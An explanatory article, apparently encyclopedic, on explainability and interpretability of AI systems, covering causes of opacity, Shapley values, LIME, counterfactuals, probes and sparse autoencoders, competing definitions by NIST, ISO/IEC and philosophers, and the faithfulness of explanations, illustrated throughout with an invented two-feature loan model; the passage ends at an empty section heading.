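# Explainability and interpretability of AI systems: disputed definitions, disputed tests, and the costs to accuracy, privacy and security

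## Opaque models and the methods used to explain them

Explainability is the extent to which a given audience can understand the reasons for an artificial intelligence (AI) system's behaviour. The audience may be the engineers who built the system, an official who inspects it, or a person whose loan application it turned down. Research on the subject is called explainable AI, or XAI. Most of it concerns machine learning, the practice of fitting a program to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. This produces a model, a mathematical function that turns an input, such as the details of a loan application, into an output, such as a score. The individual details are called features.

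Some models are easy to follow, but others are opaque, meaning that no person can directly follow how they get from input to output. Opacity matters because lenders, courts and hospitals use these models, and a decision without a reason is hard to correct or dispute.

### Why a model can be opaque to its own makers

A neural network, the kind of model behind most recent AI, consists of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has an adjustable number, called a weight or parameter. Engineers choose the arrangement of the units, the training examples and a measure of error. A procedure called gradient descent then repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to reduce the error. No one chooses the final weights or writes down a reason for any of them.

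Stein and Raidl (2026) distinguish two kinds of opacity in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*. Prediction opacity means not knowing which real-world patterns the trained model encodes. Learning opacity means not knowing how training produced that model, and it can remain even for designers with full access to the training process. The result depends on the random starting weights and the training data, and each adjustment to the weights affects later ones.

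Access, then, does not guarantee understanding. It helps to keep apart three causes of opacity: size, form and secrecy.

The most obvious cause of opacity is size. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) puts current language and multimodal models at hundreds of billions or trillions of parameters. Reading a hundred billion parameters at one per second would take more than three thousand years. The same problem can arise without a neural network, since a list of a million if-then rules is impossible to follow even if each rule is clear.

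Form concerns how the parts of a model combine. In a plain sum, each feature makes its own contribution whatever the others are. In a neural network, each layer recombines the results of the layer before, so the effect of one feature depends on the values of many others, and the intermediate quantities correspond to nothing that anyone has named. Such mathematics does not fit what the scholar Jenna Burrell, cited in *Data over dialogue* (2025), calls "the demands of human-scale reasoning". Not everyone would count form separately from size. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) takes it as an axiom that learned models differ from the classical models of science only in size. This view has some merit, since a short formula in which two features interact is still readable, and form probably makes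 models hard to understand mainly when they are also large.

Secrecy can make even a simple model opaque. COMPAS is a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. Experts designed it by hand, and it uses more than 130 factors. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, concluded from its documentation that COMPAS would be an interpretable model if its owner published it. Disclosure would remove this kind of opacity but do little about the others. *Brokerage in the Black Box* points out that even full access to a large model's weights may not reveal why it produced a particular output. Users of a commercial language model usually face all of these kinds of opacity.

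Burrell's classification of opacity, summarised in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), also includes technical illiteracy. A reader without the right training may find even a published three-line formula opaque. This kind of opacity depends on the reader, so explainability is always relative to an audience.

### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

Makers partly control how opaque a system is. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) stresses that the choice of algorithm controls the extent of technical opacity. One option is an interpretable model, which is designed to be simple enough that a person can see from the model itself how it reaches its output. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest if the person is male and aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior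 offences, or has more than three prior offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. These rules are the entire model, so anyone can apply it by hand. A learning algorithm called CORELS found them in data from Florida.

Lundberg and Lee (2017) wrote in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. Simplicity may reduce accuracy, though researchers disagree about how often. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that some systems, including language models, currently have no known version that is interpretable by design.

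The alternative is a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model has been trained. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) describes most of these methods as taking a complicated function, usually together with one input and sometimes with a distribution of data, and returning something much smaller, often a short list of numbers. The paper compares this to ordinary statistics. The average of a dataset answers one question about the data and discards nearly everything else, and a post-hoc explanation does the same to a model.

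Explanations also differ in scope: a global explanation covers the whole model, while a local explanation covers one output. The rule list for predicting arrests is a global explanation of itself. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives the example of a local explanation that briefly lists the symptoms that counted for or against one patient's diagnosis of flu. A feature can be important across the whole model but irrelevant to a particular case, or the reverse. Local explanations can still reveal general faults. In the same paper, a classifier separated online posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy, but the explanation of a single prediction showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion.

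### A loan model with two features

A small invented model makes the main types of local explanation easy to compare. A lender records two facts about each applicant. I equals 1 if the applicant's income is sufficient and 0 if it is not. N equals 1 if the applicant has no arrears, that is, no overdue debts, and 0 if there are some. The model computes

score = 0.1 + 0.2I + 0.2N + 0.4IN

and the lender approves the loan at a score of 0.6 or more. Only four kinds of applicant are possible:

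| Income sufficient (I) | No arrears (N) | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | refused |
| 1 | 0 | 0.3 | refused |
| 0 | 1 | 0.3 | refused |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | approved |

The last term of the formula, 0.4IN, is an interaction. It adds 0.4 if both facts are favourable and nothing otherwise. Without it, no applicant would reach 0.6.

The applicant has insufficient income and some arrears, so I = 0 and N = 0. The score is 0.1 and the lender refuses the loan. Since the model is interpretable, nobody needs a special method to see why. This makes it useful for testing explanations, because the reader can check each one against the complete model, which users of a large opaque model cannot do.

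### Shapley values: dividing up the shortfall

A feature attribution is a local explanation that gives each feature a number for its share in the output. The best-known way to compute one uses the Shapley value, which in cooperative game theory divides a joint cost among the players who incurred it. Lundberg and Lee built a family of explanation methods, called SHAP, on this idea.

A feature's share of the output has to be measured against something, so Sarpong and Commey (2026) ask "Compared to what?" in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. The comparison here is with a reference input, an applicant with I = 1 and N = 1, whose score is 0.9. The refused applicant scores 0.8 less, and the task is to divide that difference between income and arrears.

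For a model with n features, the share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in the set. The term v(S) is the score of a hybrid applicant, who has the refused applicant's values for the features in S and the reference applicant's values for the rest. The second bracket is the change in the score when feature i switches from the reference applicant's value to the refused applicant's. The first bracket weights each change so that the sum is the average change over all the orders in which the features could switch.

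With two features, there are only two orders in which to switch them. Switching income first lowers the reference applicant's score from 0.9 to 0.3, and switching arrears next lowers it to 0.1. In the opposite order, switching arrears lowers the score by 0.6 and switching income then lowers it by 0.2. Each feature's average change across the two orders is −0.4, so income and arrears each account for 0.4 of the 0.8 shortfall.

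The method guarantees that the shares add up to exactly 0.8. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) calls this variant Baseline Shapley and lists the property among its axioms under the name efficiency. Lundberg and Lee's original definition does not use a single reference applicant. It treats an absent feature as unknown, and the shares add up to the difference between the model's output for the case at hand and its average output. The amount of arithmetic grows quickly with the number of features. Twenty features have more than a million subsets, so software often estimates the sum over subsets from samples.

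### Local sensitivity: gradients and LIME

Another approach measures how much the real applicant's score would change if one feature changed slightly and all the others stayed the same, so it needs no reference applicant.

For a smooth function, the answer is the gradient, the list of its slopes at a given point. If I and N can take any value between 0 and 1, the slope of the score with respect to income is 0.2 + 0.4N. For the refused applicant, N is 0, so this slope is 0.2. By symmetry, the slope for arrears is also 0.2. The table shows the same result for a full step, since changing either feature alone raises the score from 0.1 to 0.3. Neither calculation reveals the interaction, because it stays at zero as long as one of the two features is zero.

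For most real models, a person cannot simply read slopes off a formula. LIME, a method from Ribeiro and colleagues, only requires querying the model. It generates variations on the case at hand, runs the model on each, and gives more weight to those closer to the original. It then fits a simple model to the results, usually a weighted sum of a few features, and presents that model's coefficients as the explanation. Because the coefficients of a weighted sum are slopes, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) group LIME with the variants of gradients in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*

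On the loan model, LIME would query all four kinds of applicant. The applicant with I = 1 and N = 1 is the furthest from the refused one because both features differ. If the weights fall off steeply with distance, that applicant hardly counts and the fitted coefficients are close to 0.2 each. If all four applicants count equally, the fit includes the jump to 0.9 and each coefficient rises to 0.4. The explanation therefore depends on a setting that somebody has to choose, which Sarpong and Commey express as the question of which neighbourhood is local. Each coefficient is about 0.2 if "local" means a narrow neighbourhood, as it does for gradients.

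### Counterfactuals: what would have got the loan

A counterfactual explanation states a change to the input that would have changed the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) introduced the idea to the debate on automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. In their example, a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 would have received the loan with an income of £45,000. The explanation describes how the decision depends on facts about the applicant, without describing the inside of the model. They proposed it as something a person could act on.

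Many changes may flip a decision, and the ideal counterfactual alters as little as possible. For the refused applicant, the search for it starts with single changes. Sufficient income alone gives 0.3, as does clearing the arrears alone, and the lender refuses the loan in both cases. Both changes together give 0.9, and the lender approves. The explanation is that the lender refused the loan because income was insufficient and there were arrears, and would have approved it with sufficient income and no arrears.

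In this example, the search is certain to find the nearest counterfactual because only one kind of applicant gets a loan. For larger models, software uses heuristic search and may return a counterfactual that is not the nearest. Günther and colleagues call the nearest input with a different decision a strong counterfactual, and any input with a different decision a weak one.

### Why the three answers differ

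Shapley values therefore give 0.4 for each feature and local sensitivity gives 0.2, while the counterfactual gives no number and requires both changes together. All three are calculated correctly. Shapley values divide the gap between the applicant and a successful applicant among the features. Local sensitivity measures the effect of making one change to the current application. The counterfactual identifies the changes needed to get the loan.

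Local sensitivity and the Shapley calculation give different results because of the interaction term. Income and arrears each contribute 0.2 on their own, and local sensitivity measures only that. The Shapley calculation also splits the 0.4 they produce jointly, adding 0.2 to each feature, so each gets 0.4. Without the interaction, both methods would give 0.2.

Explanations can mislead when someone takes the answer to one question as the answer to another. An applicant who hears that income accounts for 0.4 of the shortfall might expect sufficient income to raise the score from 0.1 to 0.5, when it would raise it only to 0.3. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) makes the broader point that counterfactual explanations and attributions address different questions. Bordt and colleagues want every explanation method to come with a clear statement of the question it answers, which for counterfactuals they give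 as "What would need to change to get a different prediction?" In practice, methods that seem to answer the same question also conflict.

### Explanations of language models

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) rather than a short list of named features, and it produces more text one token at a time. Researchers can compute attributions for tokens, but much of the effort has shifted to studying the model's internals. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to sort 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences of 2023 and 2024. About 31% dealt with concept-based explanations, a category that includes sparse autoencoders. Another 19% dealt with mechanistic interpretability, which explains a network by identifying the internal parts and computations that produce its behaviour, and 18% dealt with feature attribution.

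A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, the numbers each layer computes. Suppose a language model reads loan applications written as letters. Researchers collect a few thousand letters, label each one according to whether it mentions arrears, and record the activations at a chosen layer. They then train the probe, often just a weighted sum, to predict the label from the activations alone. If it succeeds on letters outside its training data, that layer contains information about arrears in a form the probe can use. Repeating this for each layer shows where in the network the information becomes available.

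Researchers using a probe have to decide in advance what to look for, whereas a sparse autoencoder helps them find candidate patterns without doing so. It addresses the problem that a single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. The autoencoder is a second, smaller network with two halves. One half converts the model's activations into a much longer list of numbers, and the other rebuilds the original activations from that list. Training penalises both rebuilding errors and non-zero entries in the list, so that only a few entries are active for any token. Researchers then collect the passages that activate each entry most strongly and use them to label it, for example as "overdue payments". These entries are also called features, although they are patterns inside the model and not inputs to it.

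A circuit is a set of a model's internal parts, and the connections between them, that together perform an identifiable task. To find one, researchers might run the model on two letters that are identical except that one mentions arrears, then copy the activations of a single part from one run into the other. If the model's answer changes, that part helps the mention of arrears affect the answer. Repeating the test on many parts and connections produces a diagram of the circuit. It might show that some parts detect the mention of arrears, others pass that information to the end of the letter, and others raise the probability of the word "refused".

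Chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer. Users can ask for it in the prompt, and developers train many recent models to produce it unasked. Because a language model takes its own earlier tokens as input for the next ones, the written steps can influence the answer. For the loan letter, the model might write down the low income, then the arrears, then the lender's rule, and end with a refusal. Users can read this text without special tools or access to the weights, as long as the developer lets them see it.

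## What "interpretable" and "explainable" are taken to mean

A lender could call its system explainable, or interpretable, whether it published the formula of its loan model, attached Shapley values to each refusal, or let applicants read a language model's chain of thought, and nobody could show that it had misused the word. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, list seventeen terms, from "intelligibility" to "sensemaking", that researchers often use interchangeably and without precise definitions. A buyer or regulator who asks for one of these properties may therefore get something quite different from what they had in mind.

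### Rival definitions

*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) is a chapter of the AI risk management framework published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It defines explainability as "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation" and interpretability as "the meaning of AI systems' output in the context of their designed functional purposes". It treats transparency as a separate property, the extent to which information about a system is available. Transparency covers what happened in the system, explainability covers how it reached a decision, and interpretability covers why it reached that decision and what the decision means to the user.

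The formula would make the two-feature loan model explainable in this sense. The lender would make it interpretable by telling the applicant that a score of 0.1 is far below the required 0.6, and that low income and arrears are the reason.

The distinction comes from *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), a report written for the institute. Broniatowski took it from experimental psychology, which separates people's detailed representation of something from its gist, the simple version they use to make decisions. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation is that the software detected an irregular flow of fuel, and the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic. Explanations in this sense mostly suit technical staff who want to fix or improve a system.

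NIST's *Draft taxonomy AI risk* (2021) made explainability depend on whether people can easily understand how a model operates. NIST's 2023 definition mentions only a representation of the mechanisms, so it would cover a diagram that nobody can follow, which the 2021 definition would exclude. NIST recommends tailoring descriptions to the user's role, knowledge and skill as a way to manage risk, but this is not part of the definition. It is now revising the framework, so the wording may change again.

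Many machine-learning researchers use the two words in nearly the opposite way to NIST. Gambhir and colleagues, writing for physicists, define interpretability as "the ability to understand, or approximate, the inner workings of a model", and explainability as the ability to connect this understanding to existing knowledge of the subject. A physicist might work out which visual patterns one layer of a network responds to, yet be unable to relate them to any physical quantity. That network would be interpretable but not explainable under these definitions.

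People who work with language software mostly agree with the researchers. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (Dhaini, Müller and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 15 specialists from companies and universities in nine countries. Ten tied interpretability to the model and its inner workings. Ten tied explainability to the model's outputs, "regardless of the model's inner workings and process", as one put it. Seven called the terms interchangeable, so at least two of them must also have tied interpretability to the inner workings. The sample is too small to show how common each usage is, and 94 people were invited, so those who accepted may not be typical. The interviews do show that the confusion extends beyond academic papers.

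Rudin, as quoted by Broniatowski, defines an interpretable model as one whose form is constrained so that it is "useful to someone" or respects what experts know about the domain. An explainable model is an opaque one that somebody has built a second model to explain. Rudin therefore uses the words for two kinds of system rather than two questions about the same system, and "explainable" is close to a criticism. Rudin also considers the term "explanation" misleading. The phrase "useful to someone" excludes very little unless one specifies who the person is and what they want to do.

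The standards organisations ISO and IEC avoided choosing between these usages. In the technical specification TS 6254, ISO/IEC (2025) acknowledge "a certain terminological inconsistency" and attribute it to the number of communities working on the subject. They adopt "explainability" as an umbrella term for the property that "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour". This definition does not mention mechanisms or specify how much the audience must comprehend.

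Researchers disagree about whether "interpretable" and "explainable" mean the same thing. *A global taxonomy of interpretable AI* (Graziani, Dutkiewicz and colleagues, 2022) cites six works that equate the words and eight that separate them. It lists an article by the computer scientist Zachary Lipton among those that separate them, but a page earlier it cites the same article as an example of using them interchangeably. Researchers who separate the words also disagree about how they relate. According to *GFGE* (Zhong, 2026), some argue that an interpretable model can explain its outputs by default, while others argue that an explainable model is interpretable by default but not the reverse.

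### Three properties of a model

Lipton (2016) concluded in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that "interpretability" refers to several distinct ideas. Some concern post-hoc explanations, while others concern a person's understanding of the model itself. Lipton divided the latter into three properties.

Simulatability means that a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation that leads to the output in a reasonable time. The loan model is easily simulatable. "Reasonable" is subjective, but Lipton argued that human mental capacity is so limited that the ambiguity spans only several orders of magnitude. People may therefore disagree about whether a model with fifty parameters is simulatable, but not about one with fifty billion.

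Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. In the loan model, I and N stand for facts that anyone can recognise, and 0.4 is the bonus when both favour the applicant. Lipton warned that such explanations can be fragile. In a linear model, or weighted sum, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on whether the features also include old age, infancy or a weak immune system. People in these groups probably differ from others in both how often they get vaccinated and how easily they fall ill.

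Algorithmic transparency concerns the learning procedure, not the finished model. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training converges on a unique solution, even on unseen data. Lipton found no such guarantee for modern neural networks. A linear model with a million features would be transparent in this sense, even though no person could simulate it.

Lipton used these distinctions to argue that linear models are not always more interpretable than neural networks. To match a network's accuracy, a linear model often needs heavily engineered features, and it then loses decomposability. The network can take raw inputs that people recognise. Lipton added that people have none of the three properties, since nobody can trace how another person's brain reaches a decision. Lipton concluded that papers should not call models interpretable without qualification and that "any assertion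 regarding interpretability should fix a specific definition".

### Four hard cases

The definitions agree on the loan model, which passes nearly all of them. They come apart on less convenient systems.

| Case | Simulatable (Lipton) | Decomposable (Lipton) | Explainable (NIST) | Explainable (ISO/IEC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree with 10,000 leaves | One decision, but not the whole tree | Yes, if each question is about a familiar fact | Yes | To an applicant, but probably not to an auditor |
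| Short linear formula over meaningless features | Yes | No | Yes | Perhaps to its engineers, but not to an applicant |
| Published weights of a huge network | No | No | Arguably | No |
| Fluent but false rationale for an opaque model | No | No | Only if a representation may be false | No, though the audience may believe otherwise |

A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions in which each path ends in a leaf that contains the decision. In a well-balanced tree with 10,000 leaves, no decision takes more than 14 questions. A refused applicant could read the relevant questions in a minute, but an auditor who wants to know whether a higher income can ever turn an approval into a refusal would need software to compare thousands of leaves. Lipton anticipated this case and suggested two versions of simulatability, one based on the size of the whole model and the other on the work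 needed to reach a single output.

The short formula has the opposite problem. Suppose a lender's score is a weighted sum of three features, each a mixture of several hundred details from a bank account. The score is easy to reproduce with a calculator, but no one can say what a high value for the second feature means.

The loan model can illustrate how much depends on the choice of features. Let A = I + N and B = I − N. The formula then becomes

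score = 0.1 + 0.2A + 0.1A² − 0.1B²

This gives the same four scores and decisions as before, and it is still short and easy to compute. But B is the difference between an income flag and an arrears flag, which doesn't correspond to anything an applicant would recognise, and the effect of having both facts in the applicant's favour no longer has its own term. The model has therefore become less decomposable without behaving differently, which shows that decomposability depends on how a model is written down as well as on the model itself.

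Publishing a large network's weights makes the network transparent in NIST's sense, because the information is available. It may also make the network explainable, depending on how one reads "a representation of the mechanisms". The weights and the network's layout together represent the mechanism completely, but nobody understands the reasons for the network's behaviour by looking at them, so they do not satisfy the ISO/IEC definition.

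Several definitions do not require an explanation to be true. Suppose the lender's system also produces a paragraph attributing the refusal to a short employment history, which the model never considered. Broniatowski quotes a widely used definition by Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, under which interpretability is the ability to explain or present output to a human in understandable terms. The paragraph is understandable, and this definition does not require it to be true. Broniatowski's own definition of explanation does require an accurate description of the mechanism, but NIST's 2023 definition dropped the word "accurately". Under the ISO/IEC wording, the paragraph fails because an applicant who believes it has not comprehended the real reasons. It could still pass a careless test, such as a questionnaire asking applicants whether they feel they understand the decision.

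Lipton describes a system in which one model learned to choose actions and another learned to put the first model's strategy into words by imitating explanations that human players had given. Such explanations may sound right without describing what the first model does. Researchers call an explanation's accuracy about the model faithfulness, and it has to be tested separately from whether people understand the explanation.

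### The argument from plural purposes

Some writers conclude from this disorder that nobody will ever find a single definition. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People want explanations of AI systems for different purposes.
2. A good explanation is one that serves the purpose for which somebody wants it.
3. An explanation that serves one purpose may fail another, and no single property serves them all.
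4. Therefore "interpretable" and "explainable" name several properties, and any definition that picks out one of them leaves out the rest.

Explanations clearly serve different purposes. ISO/IEC list ten groups with an interest in them, including developers, auditors and the people a system makes decisions about. Developers may want to find bugs, users to decide how far to rely on a system, and companies to show that they comply with the law. Lipton found similarly varied aims in research papers, including trust, the discovery of causes, and fairness.

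Lipton also observed that, across these aims, people ask for interpretability when a model's accuracy on test data leaves out something they care about. One model predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than others. The prediction was correct because hospitals treated asthma patients more aggressively. But if a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, those patients would have received less of the treatment that was keeping them alive, a danger that accuracy figures could not have revealed.

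We can't choose between explanations by truth alone, because several explanations of the same decision can be true. The refused applicant's Shapley values, gradient and counterfactual are all correct, and the counterfactual is preferable only because the applicant wants the loan. This answers a possible objection to the second premise, that an explanation is good if it is true, whatever anyone wants it for.

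The third premise is less secure, and it looks false for the loan model. The applicant, the auditor and the developer can all work out what they need from the same formula. With a tree of 10,000 leaves, they need different things. The path to one leaf helps the applicant but is almost useless to the auditor. The premise holds for models too large for anyone to take in whole, because somebody has to choose what to show, and that choice depends on the purpose. Most systems that worry regulators are large, so the exception for small models matters little.

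The conclusion claims more than the premises support. A word can have a single meaning that leaves a blank to fill in. "Suitable clothing" means the same in summer and winter, although a coat is suitable only in one of them. The ISO/IEC definition has a blank of this kind in the phrase "a given human audience". *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) writes the same idea as a mathematical problem:

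choose the parameters θ that minimise the error of f(z; θ), such that f is "interpretable" for h

Here f is the model, z its input and h whoever has to understand it. The quotation marks are in the original, and the paper describes the formal conditions for satisfying the constraint as an open question. The argument from purposes allows a definition that leaves these conditions unspecified, but it counts against a single test, because the conditions must be specified before anyone can measure whether a model meets them.

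The hard cases show more directly that the words name several properties. The large tree is decomposable, but nobody can simulate all of it. The formula over meaningless features is easy to simulate but not decomposable. Since each property can occur without the other, simulatability and decomposability are different properties, whatever anyone's purposes are.

### Miller: explanations answer a contrast

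The computer scientist Tim Miller made the purpose of an explanation more precise by drawing on research into how people explain things to each other. He treats "interpretability" and "explainability" as equivalent, and Graziani and colleagues report his definition as "the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision". An explanation is an interaction between two parties that depends on context and mentions only a few causes. Sokol and Flach credit the same research with showing that people prefer contrastive statements. Someone who asks why a thing happened usually wants to know why it happened rather than something else.

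The loan applicant with low income and arrears can ask at least two such questions. The first is why the lender refused the loan rather than approving it, and the answer is that the applicant's income was too low and there were arrears. The second is why the applicant's score was 0.1 rather than the 0.3 that a neighbour with an equally low income received. The answer is the arrears, and mentioning income would only distract because it does not differ between the two.

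Miller's view supports the premise that good explanations are relative to a purpose, but it also makes this relativity manageable, because anyone can write down the contrast and check an answer against it. If Miller is right, anyone testing explanations must first state the contrast and then find out whether people can identify the causes that made the difference. Testers should score each contrast separately, and they should not reward completeness, because an explanation that lists every cause has not selected the relevant ones.

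This account fits a person asking about one decision better than it fits a regulator checking a model for errors. The regulator may not know which contrast to ask about, and may be inspecting the model to find it. The regulator would want a more complete explanation than Miller's research suggests people normally want.

### Krishnan: measure the ends instead

The philosopher Maya Krishnan doubts that the concepts deserve so much effort. Her paper *Against Interpretability*, as summarised by Pedeferri (2021) in a work of the same name, challenges the belief that a "black box problem" exists.

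Krishnan first argues that defining an interpretable system as one people can understand replaces one undefined word with another. The definition also leaves open whether people should understand the prediction, the process that produced it, or the justification for it. These can differ greatly. If we ask a person why they gave an answer, a report on the firing of their neurons could be true but would not give their reasons. Likewise, a trace of a neural network's calculations may describe the causes of a refusal without justifying it. The loan formula has the same limitation, since it shows that arrears lowered the score but not whether arrears are a good reason to refuse somebody credit.

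Krishnan applies this to formal definitions. A mathematician can define sparsity, for example, as having few non-zero parameters. But judging whether sparsity captures interpretability requires an adequate account of interpretability to compare it with, and Krishnan argues that there is none.

Krishnan proposes looking past interpretability to the reasons for wanting it, such as reliability, justification and the absence of discrimination. Interpretability is at best one means to these ends. If Krishnan is right, nobody should try to score a system's interpretability. A lender worried about discrimination should compare refusal rates and errors between groups of applicants, which it can do without examining the model's inner workings.

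This is good advice when the goal can be measured, but Lipton's account of why people demand interpretability suggests that often it can't be. Ethics and legality are hard to express as numbers that a model can optimise, and the pneumonia model had passed the obvious numerical test. People ask to see how a model works partly because they do not yet know what to measure. An applicant who wants to dispute a refusal also needs grounds specific to their case, which group statistics do not provide. Pedeferri likewise defends explainability as a way to protect people's right to understand how systems assess them, and notes that Krishnan does not claim a "decisive case for the abandonment of the concepts".

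### Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher: explanation is not the problem

In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) respond to the confusion differently, arguing that philosophers of science, who have worked on explanation for decades, already have good accounts of it. They argue that four well-known accounts apply to neural networks as they would to anything else in science. On these accounts, an explanation may deduce an event from general laws and particular facts, show that statistical laws make it probable, describe the causal processes that led to it, or describe the parts of a mechanism and what they do.

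Their example is an 18-layer network that sorts mammograms into four categories of breast density. A deductive explanation of one classification would list every weight, the network's layout, the numbers that make up the image, and the rule that the network assigns each image to the most probable category. The classification follows logically from these premises. The list would be far too long for anyone to take in, but on this account it is still an explanation.

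The central claim is that an explanation remains an explanation however complex it becomes. Suppose a conclusion follows from a law, and somebody replaces the law with twenty detailed laws that together entail it. The conclusion still follows, though the deduction is harder to grasp. Erasmus and colleagues argue the same for the other three accounts of explanation. Understanding, by contrast, depends on the person as well as the explanation, and complexity can prevent it. Being able to explain something is necessary for understanding it, but not sufficient.

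Interpretation then has a precise role: it is something one does to an explanation to produce another, more understandable one. One way is to narrow what the explanation covers. A network that computes the absolute value of a number follows the rule |x|, but for someone interested only in positive numbers the rule is simply x. The loan model allows the same move. For applicants with arrears, N is 0 and the formula shrinks to

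score = 0.1 + 0.2I

The score cannot exceed 0.3, so the lender refuses everyone in this group. The shorter formula is exact. Other interpretations instead replace a complicated function with a similar but simpler one, and LIME does this and also narrows the scope.

Some philosophers object that an explanation must suit its audience, so a list of weights that helps nobody understand is not an explanation. Erasmus and colleagues answer that this confuses a poor explanation with no explanation. One can choose whichever of the four accounts suits the occasion without making the audience's reaction part of the definition of "explanation".

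If every neural network is already explainable, as Erasmus and colleagues hold, then publishing a network's weights satisfies a demand for explainable AI, which is not what the people making that demand want. Erasmus and colleagues accept this and say that the demand should be for understanding. ISO/IEC instead include comprehension in the definition of explainability. To that extent the disagreement is about words, and both sides face the difficulty that one person may understand what another does not. Beisbart (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, notes that "interpretability" in computer science need not have the meaning it has in philosophy or ordinary language. A sound philosophical theory may therefore not settle what engineers and regulators should mean by the term.

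The theory is more useful for assessing false rationales. For Erasmus and colleagues, an explanation must represent the world accurately, so the paragraph about employment history is not an explanation, even if it satisfies many people. If they are right, evaluators need separate tests for accuracy and understanding. They can test accuracy without users by comparing the explanation with the model. To test understanding, they have to give people the original explanation and the interpretation and see which one leaves them better able to answer questions about the system. This second test compares the two for a particular audience and does not grade the model itself.

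### A formal definition for each purpose

Another response is to define a correct explanation formally for each purpose. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) argues that popular methods do not address well-defined problems. For example, they systematically attribute importance to features that are independent of what the model is supposed to predict. Whether this is an error depends on the question being asked. A model may use such a feature to cancel noise in another, so the attribution could be correct about the model but misleading about the world. Haufe and colleagues want researchers to state the problem formally before designing a method, and expect this to produce many notions of a correct explanation, each tied to a use.

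Counterfactuals show how this can work. Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that feature attribution has no agreed formal definition, whereas a counterfactual has a concrete objective: find the smallest change that alters the prediction. For the loan model the task is to

minimise d(x, x′) such that score(x′) ≥ 0.6

where x is the refused applicant, x′ is a changed version of the same applicant, and d measures how far apart they are. If d counts the facts that differ, this gives the counterfactual already found, in which both facts change. An applicant who could clear the arrears in a month but would need years to raise their income might prefer a d that measures time. The same formula then serves a slightly different purpose.

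Industries can also write their own definitions. *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (2025) proposes that experts in a field agree on a list of constraints, and that a model counts as interpretable only if it satisfies them all. For example, a lender might require that the model use no more than ten features and that a higher income never lower an applicant's score. Software could check both conditions, and lenders with the same list would mean the same thing by "interpretable".

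*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) offers a single formal definition, inference equivariance, and argues that it covers the informal definitions already in use, including Miller's. In mathematics, equivariance means that translating and then computing gives the same result as computing and then translating. For interpretability, this would mean that a person who translates a case into familiar terms and reasons about it in those terms reaches the same conclusion as the model. Even if such a definition covers every case, somebody still has to specify the person and the translation, so it would unify the definitions without producing a single score.

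If each purpose should have its own formal definition, measurement becomes easier but less general. Each purpose has its own criterion and often its own right answer, so researchers can, for example, rank methods for finding the smallest change to a loan application that would reverse the decision. They cannot say which method is best overall, and a method's high score for one purpose is no evidence of how well it serves another.

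Krishnan's objection applies here in a weaker form. A formal definition may be exact and still miss its purpose, but people can investigate this without a theory of interpretability. To find out whether "fewest changed facts" is a good definition for loan applicants, a lender could give them the resulting advice and see how many manage to follow it. Mathematics can show that clearing the arrears and raising income is the smallest change that would secure the loan, but not whether the applicant can do either. Zhong, who defines interpretability by the understanding an observer can derive, says that such definitions are not measurement scales, because what counts as understandable depends on a person's task and background knowledge.

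## Faithfulness: whether an explanation matches the model

An explanation can suit its audience and still be wrong about the model, as the invented paragraph about employment history was. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents what the model does, and plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that researchers often failed to say which of the two they were measuring.

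Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge will trust it even though it doesn't describe how the model reached the prediction.

An explanation can also help users without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that supposedly highlights the words a model relied on. It actually highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users find highlighted words more convincing than highlighted punctuation, so they follow the model more often when it is right and do better at their task. But because the highlights are random, they don't show which words the model used.

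### Why there is no answer key

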